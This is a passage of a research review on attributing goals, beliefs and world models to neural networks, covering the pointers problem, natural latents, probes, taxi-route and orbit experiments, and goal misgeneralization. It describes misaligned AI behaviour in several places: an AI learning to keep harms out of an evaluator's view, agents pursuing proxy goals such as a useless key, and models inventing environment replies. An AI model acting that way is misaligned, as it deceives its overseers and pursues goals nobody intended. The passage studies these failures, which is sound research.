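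Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue that their measure allows for misrepresentation, because information has negative value when it harms the system. Their example is a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims away from it. But this bacterium seems to use accurate information badly rather than misrepresent where the food is. The definition also has trouble with ordinary errors. If a state occurs when food is on the left 90% of the time and on the right the other 10%, its content can include both possibilities in those proportions, so the state isn't false when food is on the right. The definition doesn't separate an outcome from its signal either. If food and its smell always occur together, p̂(y₀ | x₀) covers both.

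The definition suits networks even less well. A trained network doesn't maintain itself. Its parameters stay the same whether its inputs are informative or random, so measured by survival, it has no more semantic information than a rock. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow other viability functions, so an investigator could replace survival with success at chess. But they set out to avoid definitions in which a scientist supplies the goal. They concede that the scientist chooses the viability function too, and defend survival as a near-universal choice because an agent almost always has to survive to achieve anything else. A chess network's file stays on the disk whether it wins or loses a game, so its survival doesn't depend on the game. Over a longer period, its owners might delete it for losing. The meaningful information would then be whatever helped it keep its owners satisfied, which may have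 little to do with what the network represents during a game.

### The pointers problem

People care about many things they will never observe, such as whether strangers are happy. They want the strangers to be happy, not merely to seem happy. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth describes such things as *latent variables*, which are quantities in a person's model of the world that the person has to infer because they can't observe them directly.

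His first example is an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI could conclude that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news. It would have learned what affects the person's *estimate* of how good a world is, although the person cares about the world itself.

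More observation of the person's choices doesn't solve this, because behaviour depends only on estimates. Let u(X) be the utility of the true state X, and let h be the record of everything an agent has observed and done. Now define a second utility function that depends only on the record:

v(h) = E[u(X) | h].

For an agent whose model of the world is fixed, u and v have the same expected value under every policy, so the same policies are best for both goals. In the water tank example, u is 1 if the tank is full and 0 otherwise. If a gauge reading of "full" makes the agent 95% sure that the tank is full, v is 0.95 for that record. If the agent moved the needle itself, v is much lower, so even an agent with the goal v has no reason to tamper with the gauge. Unlike u, v has the agent's whole theory of tanks and gauges built into it. As with the strange goals in the previous section, we have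 to exclude v by preferring simple goals.

The *pointers problem* is to work out what, if anything, in the world or in another agent's model corresponds to a latent variable in one agent's model, and what "corresponds" means. Sometimes nothing corresponds to the variable. If someone values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, an AI can't find what they care about. An AI that adopts a person's model to understand their values also adopts the model's mistakes. If it uses a better model instead, that model may not contain the person's variables.

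### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) solve part of this problem. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent Bob uses.

The tank shows how this can fail. Suppose it is full half the time, and two gauges each show its state correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. They agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Alice explains the agreement by the state of the tank. Bob doesn't believe in the tank and thinks the second gauge copies the first with 82% reliability. They make identical predictions about the gauges. But Bob's latent is just the first reading, which leaves 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the tank.

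Wentworth and Lorell call a latent Λ *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- *Redundancy*: either observation alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from any large enough chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one chunk give no further information about a distant chunk.

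They assume that both agents' latents satisfy mediation, and prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. If it is natural, each observation determines it, so the observations share it. Bob's latent must account for everything they share, so it determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob can use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, as he did with the gauges. For the guarantee to cover these choices, each observation must determine Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents' latents are natural, each determines the other.

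The theorem also holds approximately. If X₁ and X₂ each leave little uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent also leaves little uncertainty about it. Suppose each observation is a hundred readings from one gauge, all with independent errors. Either set almost certainly reveals whether the tank is full. Any latent Bob uses to explain the readings will nearly determine this too, even if he doesn't believe there is a tank.

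This answers part of the problem precisely, but the answer depends on which observations Alice and Bob use. If both gauges take their readings from one float, the natural latent is the float's position, even when the float sticks and stops tracking the water level. To pick out the water level, they would have to include an observation that doesn't depend on the float.

A natural latent also may not exist. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the observations are independent given that shared value. The theorem requires identical predictions about the observations, which a person and a better-informed AI may not make. Even when the theorem guarantees that a translation exists, the translation may be too complex to find. However, Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence that people and networks share many concepts in practice. For example, babies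 learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word.

### When a state in a language model is a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, start from what researchers can measure. They look for a representation of truth, meaning some way for a language model to mark a sentence internally as true or false and use the mark in choosing its output. They propose four requirements for treating such marks as beliefs, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

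- *Accuracy*: the marks are mostly right for claims where we expect the model to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: the marks roughly obey logic and probability, and stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence.
- *Uniformity*: one method of reading the marks works across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on the marks when it decides what to output.

The accuracy requirement still allows some beliefs to be false. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Once we understand the language, we can discover that the speaker is wrong about something else.

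Many properties, such as "true and easy to verify online" or "believed by most Westerners", coincide with truth on any usable set of test sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein found a simpler case in earlier work. Azaria and Mitchell's probes seemed to detect truth, but their data contained no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Adding negations to the data is easy, but separating truth from every other property that coincides with it is much harder. Several of these properties also pass the consistency tests researchers have used, so coherence doesn't rule them out either.

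A uniform encoding would help most with new subjects, but the evidence for one is mixed. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction representing truth in a model's activations can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. By contrast, *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports that small networks encoded their beliefs along a coordinate shared across contexts. This result does not transfer directly to large models.

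A researcher can test use by changing a mark and watching the output. Suppose a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If marking "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false makes it choose the newspaper, it was probably relying on the original mark. But the effect of a belief on behaviour depends on the model's goal. True beliefs help both a model that is trying to inform someone and a model that is trying to deceive them, but the two will write different things. A test of use therefore needs an assumption about the goal, much as Baker and colleagues needed to know the environment to infer a goal. Herrmann and Levinstein focused on internal states partly because language models' behaviour was so limited. Language models that work as agents now provide more behaviour to check a belief against.

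The philosopher Jacqueline Harding also requires that a representation be able to misrepresent. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this redundant for beliefs, because a model that marks sentences as true or false can always mark one wrongly. Their argument works if the marks stand for truth, but if they stand for what most Westerners believe, marking a popular falsehood as "true" is not a mistake.

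### Differences that no situation reveals

Two beliefs can differ even if they are true in exactly the same situations. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, someone believes that a jar holds seven biscuits but doesn't believe that squaring the number of biscuits gives 49, although the two claims are true of exactly the same jars. Philosophers call such differences *hyperintensional*. The difference between "the tank is full" and "the gauge reads full" is not hyperintensional, because a broken gauge can make one true and the other false.

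McGregor and colleagues' framework describes a system's beliefs as an imagined environment. They list as a limitation that it cannot distinguish the belief that there are seven biscuits from the belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, because any environment with seven biscuits fits both. Any criterion that treats a belief as a probability for each state of the world, as Biehl and Virgo's does, has the same limitation. The difference between the two beliefs matters because it affects how a system processes information. Someone who has counted the biscuits but never squared the number will take longer to answer a question about the square, and may get it wrong.

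Probes can detect some differences of this kind. If you know whose turn it is in Othello, labeling each disc as black or white gives the same information as labeling it as the current player's or the opponent's. Linear probes could read only the second labeling from Othello-GPT, which is evidence about the form in which the network stores the position. It doesn't establish when two forms should count as two beliefs, and McGregor and colleagues suspect that a formal account would need significant additional machinery.

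Error is easier to formalise, but only after someone has chosen the content. In Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's notation, a network misrepresents a state of the world w when

g(f₁(α(w))) ≠ φ(w).

The left side is what the probe reads from the network, and φ(w) is what it should read. When the candle is under the thermostat, the two sides differ if φ is whether the room is cold, and match if φ is whether the strip is cold. Mutual information, semantic information and natural latents all have exact definitions, but none picks out the right φ in every case. Demski intends his phrase "optimized to reflect" to pick it out, but he gives no formula for the phrase, and he thinks there are many notions of optimization to consider besides the historical and structural ones.

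## Whether the attributions predict behaviour in new situations

When we say that the tank-filling agent wants a full tank, and not just a gauge that reads "full", we predict that it will start filling again if it discovers that the gauge has stuck. We could not get this prediction from a list of what the agent did while the gauge worked.

Predicting behaviour in new situations matters on every view of goals and world models. For Dennett, successful prediction makes an attribution correct. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg look inside the network, but they also wanted the concept of a world model to bear on whether good performance carries over to unfamiliar inputs. Someone who thinks that "goal" covers several different properties still needs a reason to attribute any of them instead of just listing past behaviour, and predicting new behaviour would give them one.

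Failed predictions can be hard to interpret. Suppose someone attributes a map of a city to a network, and the network gets lost. The network may have no map, in which case the attribution is wrong. The criterion for attributing a map may have been too easy to meet. Or the network may have a good map but have lost track of its position.

### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. They used records of real taxi rides to generate routes on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north, north-west, north", with no description of the streets. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the distances,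 and a third from random walks.

All three networks passed the usual tests of whether they had learned the city's layout. Their top-ranked turn was nearly always legal, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. Linear probes recovered the taxi's current intersection from the activations in at least 91% of examples.

Vafa and colleagues argue that predicting the next step is too easy a test. They imagine a version of Connect Four on a board seven columns wide and 1,000 rows high, in which the players continue until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

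Their own criterion concerns whole continuations. A network recovers the structure of its world if, for every state q and every sequence s that leads to q,

{continuations the network allows after s} = {continuations that are legal from q}.

In practice, they count the network as allowing a turn if it gives that turn a probability above 1%. *Compression* measures how often the network allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. *Distinction* compares two routes that lead to different states. Some continuations are legal in only one of the two states, and distinction recall is the share of these that the network also allows in only that state.

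The researchers also tested the networks with detours. While a network gave directions, they replaced some of its turns with random legal ones, always leaving a valid route to the destination.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
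| Shortest, altered distances | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

A driver with a map would find another way after a detour. The first two networks usually failed when the researchers replaced one turn in ten. The third did much better, but only 51% of its routes were valid when the researchers replaced 75% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest.

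Finally, they drew the map implied by the third network's directions, using real streets and inventing one only when a route required it. The map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers across other streets. They also drew a map from correct directions with random errors added at the same rate as the network's errors, and this map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

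Language models had a similar problem with logic puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further statements after each set, which gave it a compression score of 0.21.

### A good map and a poor sense of position

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network's activations and concluded that the network has a highly accurate map. For each intersection, they took the average activations when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. Using these differences, they identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

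They then edited the activations to move the taxi, in effect, to another intersection one move from its destination. The network chose the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 such cases. When they used the vectors of random intersections instead, it chose that move 8% of the time. The network also represents the compass direction of the destination. Removing that representation left its moves legal but made it much worse at reaching distant destinations.

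The illegal turns seem to come from the way the network stores its map. The vectors for about 4,500 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so many of them overlap. If the signal for the true position is weak, noise can make another intersection's vector more active, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but not at the true position. The signal is weakest when the taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its destination. This almost never happened in training, where rides typically started 9 moves from the destination. The test rides that produced the strange map started a median of 32 moves away.

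As a check, Beckmann and colleagues added the vector for the correct intersection after every move. The share of these test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success on the hardest detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69.

This network's failures are mostly evidence that it loses track of its position, and much weaker evidence that it lacks a map. They are also evidence against using compression to test whether a network recognises that two routes lead to the same place. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, and in every pair the activations gave the correct shared intersection after both routes, but the network failed the compression test on 94 of them.

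But 28% of the hardest detour rides still failed after the repair. Someone who knew only that the network had an accurate map would have overestimated how well it handles detours. To predict the failures, they would also have needed to know when the network loses track of its location.

In the networks trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% to 17% of intersections with 90% accuracy, so the collapse of these networks does count against attributing a map to them. The original probes did much better on average, perhaps because an average over examples gives most weight to the busiest intersections.

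Some of the failures also depend on the design of the network and the test. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers substantially improved performance on the taxi task, while widening them hardly helped. Its test rides require no longer planning than its training rides, so a planning failure is less likely to be mistaken for a faulty map. In all of these experiments the researchers already knew the true map, so the results don't show how to test for a map when the true one is unknown.

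### Orbits and the law of gravity

The taxi tests evaluate a network on its original task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test what a network learns easily when given a new task. If the network has a certain world model, it should generalise from a few examples in a way that fits that model.

A simple version of the test uses a counter that moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The investigator labels each position 0 or 1 at random, trains the network further on a few sequences labelled by where they end, and checks how it labels others. A network that relies on positions should give the same label to sequences that end in the same place and, over many random labellings, often give different labels to sequences that end in different places.

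A transformer that always predicted legal moves scored 0.48 on the first requirement and 0.68 on the second, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Pretraining didn't help on Othello, where a transformer trained on games scored 0.70 and 0.62, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for one that started from random parameters. The trained networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both.

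This tendency doesn't rule out a more detailed model. The random-walk taxi network also gives similar vectors to intersections with the same legal turns, but the vectors still differ enough to identify nearly every intersection.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each represented as a sequence of positions. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them.

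For our own solar system, the network received 1% of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor. It was also trained on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and a program searched for a formula that matched its predictions. On five samples of systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three didn't include the distance at all. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities as inputs.

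These failures are good evidence that the network had not learned Newtonian mechanics. They are weaker evidence that it had no world model, because the test compares the network with one particular model. The task may also have caused part of the difficulty, though not the missing distances. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on the planet's mass, so a network given only positions has little information about that mass, which appears in the formula.

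*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol. The network therefore had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it did so only roughly. The best linear function of its representations of the symbols matched the true coordinates with an R² of 0.86. The network could hardly have computed a force without accurate distances.

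Liu and colleagues trained new networks on simplified orbits of one planet, using continuous coordinates. They added noise to the past positions during training to make the networks less sensitive to their own small errors. They then varied the number of past positions available to a network and used linear probes to look for two kinds of quantity.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
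|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given a long history of a planet's positions apparently fits an ellipse to the orbit and continues along it, as Johannes Kepler might have done, whereas a network given only two positions represents the gravitational force. The networks with longer histories made more accurate predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Accuracy on orbits therefore isn't evidence for attributing Newton's theory to a network rather than ellipse-fitting. To distinguish these attributions, an investigator would need situations where they lead to different predictions, such as when a passing star pulls a planet off its ellipse.

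The force is also less surprising to find in the network with two positions. If Δt is the time between positions, then approximately

next position = 2 · (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration · Δt².

A network that predicts the next position correctly must compute something equivalent to acceleration, which is force per unit mass. The probe doesn't show whether the network would use this quantity when learning a new task, which is what the 2025 test examined.

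### Skilled agents that pursue the wrong thing

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave early demonstrations of the corresponding failure for goals. Its best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

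An observer could not have predicted this from the training levels, however many they watched. In those levels, the agent reaches the coin exactly when it reaches the end, so both goals predict the same behaviour.

The training process has the same problem. Both goals earn the full reward of 10 on every level, so the reward doesn't favour learning one over the other. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent tends to learn whichever is easier.

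Changing a small number of training levels can be enough to separate the goals. When the coin was placed randomly in 2% of training levels, the agent went after it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

In another game, the agent got a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It seems to have learned to pursue keys as a goal, although they were only a means of opening chests.

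These failures are evidence against the attribution "it wants the coin", but not against the agent having a goal. Langosco and colleagues make this distinction precise using Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. They count behaviour as *goal misgeneralisation* if it earns low reward but describing the system as an agent still predicts the behaviour better than describing it as a device.

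The researchers checked the definition on simple paths through a grid. When a policy travelled efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, the agent description took 14.1 nats and the device description took 30. When a policy got stuck after the researchers moved its starting point, the agent description took 72 nats and the device description took 69, and the probability that the policy was an agent was only 0.07. So the criterion can distinguish skilled pursuit of the wrong goal from a loss of skill. The researchers concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and that choosing a useful prior over goals is hard.

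A surprising behaviour can refute one goal attribution without showing which goal should replace it. The CoinRun agent's goal might have been to reach the wall at the end or just to keep moving right, so the researchers made the wall permeable. On all 114 occasions when the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going, which supports "move right". But the agent's *critic*, a component that estimates future reward and guides the training of the policy, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, which fits the goal of reaching the wall. The goal of the trained system is therefore ambiguous here, as Kenton and colleagues' analysis of such components as separate agents would suggest.

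Training data sometimes don't determine the right behaviour in a new situation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward was compatible with seeking either yellow things or lines, so whether this choice was a mistake depends on which goal was intended.

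### Using a skill when it is only part of the task

A language model usually receives its goal in words, so investigators know what it is supposed to pursue, but not whether it pursues that goal as well as it can. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* tests this by comparing a model's performance on a task with the best performance its separately measured skills would allow.

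In one of its tests, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure a block as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, the model only estimates one block's height. The researchers use the errors from that test to simulate how well the model would choose blocks if it measured just as carefully in the tower task. A model that matches this simulated performance scores 1.

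In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one version, it also had to build the towers while the environment replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted passages from Wikipedia as distractions. The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

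Most of the models didn't use their skills fully. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1, and may have reached it given the uncertainty in their scores. Encouraging the models to try harder helped only somewhat.

Scores were fairly consistent across tasks, which is the most important result for prediction. If a low score on towers predicts a low score on a different task, it does more than summarise the first test. But all the tasks involved blocks, and several shared the same subtasks, so the situations were only modestly new. A low score also doesn't establish that a model lacks motivation, because the model may have failed to notice that a skill it had just shown was needed again. Newer models, including those that reason at length before acting, may behave differently.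 The researchers tried some reasoning models but left them out because they often invented the environment's replies.

### A key that opens nothing

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses behavioural tests and probes to study GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model has to reach a goal square in a grid given as text. The researchers first rotated the grids, reflected them, or swapped the start and the goal, which left the difficulty unchanged. None of these changes made a significant difference, so the attribution "it is trying to reach the goal square" still held under some easy changes of situation.

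Next they added keys. When a locked door blocked the path, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that were not on a best path, 75% went towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs.

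The researchers suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it resembles the agent that collected too many keys, although the model's association would come from text and compete with an explicit instruction. The goal in the prompt predicts most of the model's moves, but an observer who also knew how the model responds to keys would predict them better.

A wrong move can also come from a false belief about the grid. To test this, the researchers trained small nonlinear probes to reconstruct the grid from the activations. The probes classified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The researchers then checked whether the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid.

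On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the grid reconstructed to represent its beliefs. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, about 58% were optimal on the reconstructed one, which suggests that the model may have been acting sensibly on an imprecise map of its surroundings. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two of the four possible moves in an open grid often lead towards the goal, so even a randomly misplaced map would make many mistakes count as optimal. The true grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the reconstructed one did, so the attributed beliefs did not improve on assuming that the model saw the grid correctly. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several likely positions for the model and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as optimal.

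Probes for plans were most accurate on the next move, which they predicted correctly 66% of the time after the model had finished reasoning and 42% of the time before. They predicted all of the first five moves correctly at most 7% of the time. This is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing each move independently, but it is much weaker evidence of a plan than the interventions on the Sokoban network provided. Interventions on GPT-OSS-20B had little effect unless the researchers changed all the layers at once, so it is unclear whether the model uses the map and plans that the probes decode. We can't tell from these results whether a failure lies in the model's beliefs or in the probe.

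### Utility functions fitted to stated preferences

All these experiments begin with a goal that somebody chose, whereas *Utility Engineering* (2025) looks for goals that nobody specified. It asks language models to choose between outcomes and tests whether a single utility function can represent their choices. It reports that more capable models have more coherent preferences, and treats this as a sign of emerging value systems.

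Few of the possible sets of answers are coherent in this way. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, so a model choosing between the outcomes in each pair could answer in 2⁴⁵ ways. Only 10! of these, about one in ten million, fit a ranking from best to worst. If a model's answers do fit a ranking, some of them will predict many of the others.

A utility function can also be used to predict choices between gambles. Suppose a model's choices give three outcomes the utilities 0, 6 and 10. A coin toss between the worst and the best has an expected utility of 5, so the model should prefer the middle outcome. If the chance of the best outcome rises to 70%, the gamble's expected utility is 7 and the model should take it. *Utility Engineering* tests for this property, which checks the attribution much better than another question of the original kind would.

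Incoherent answers would count against representing the model's goals by a utility function, but not necessarily against its having goals, since the person who couldn't rank a writing career against two legal ones has goals and would also fail the test. Coherence alone can't distinguish a model's own values from values it has copied, because a model that reproduced one thoughtful person's opinions would pass.

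The fitted function would also need to stay stable when irrelevant details change. If a model's choice depends on the order of the options or the wording of the question, the function partly describes how the questions were asked. Herrmann and Levinstein set the same requirement for beliefs, that a model's marks for truth not change when a sentence is rephrased. Even perfectly stable answers wouldn't show that the model acts on them. Testing that would mean giving it tasks in which it can bring about one of the outcomes only by accepting less of another, and checking whether the function fitted to its answers predicts what it does. The function might fail this test, since GPT-OSS-20B had explicit instructions about where to go and still went out of its way for the useless key.
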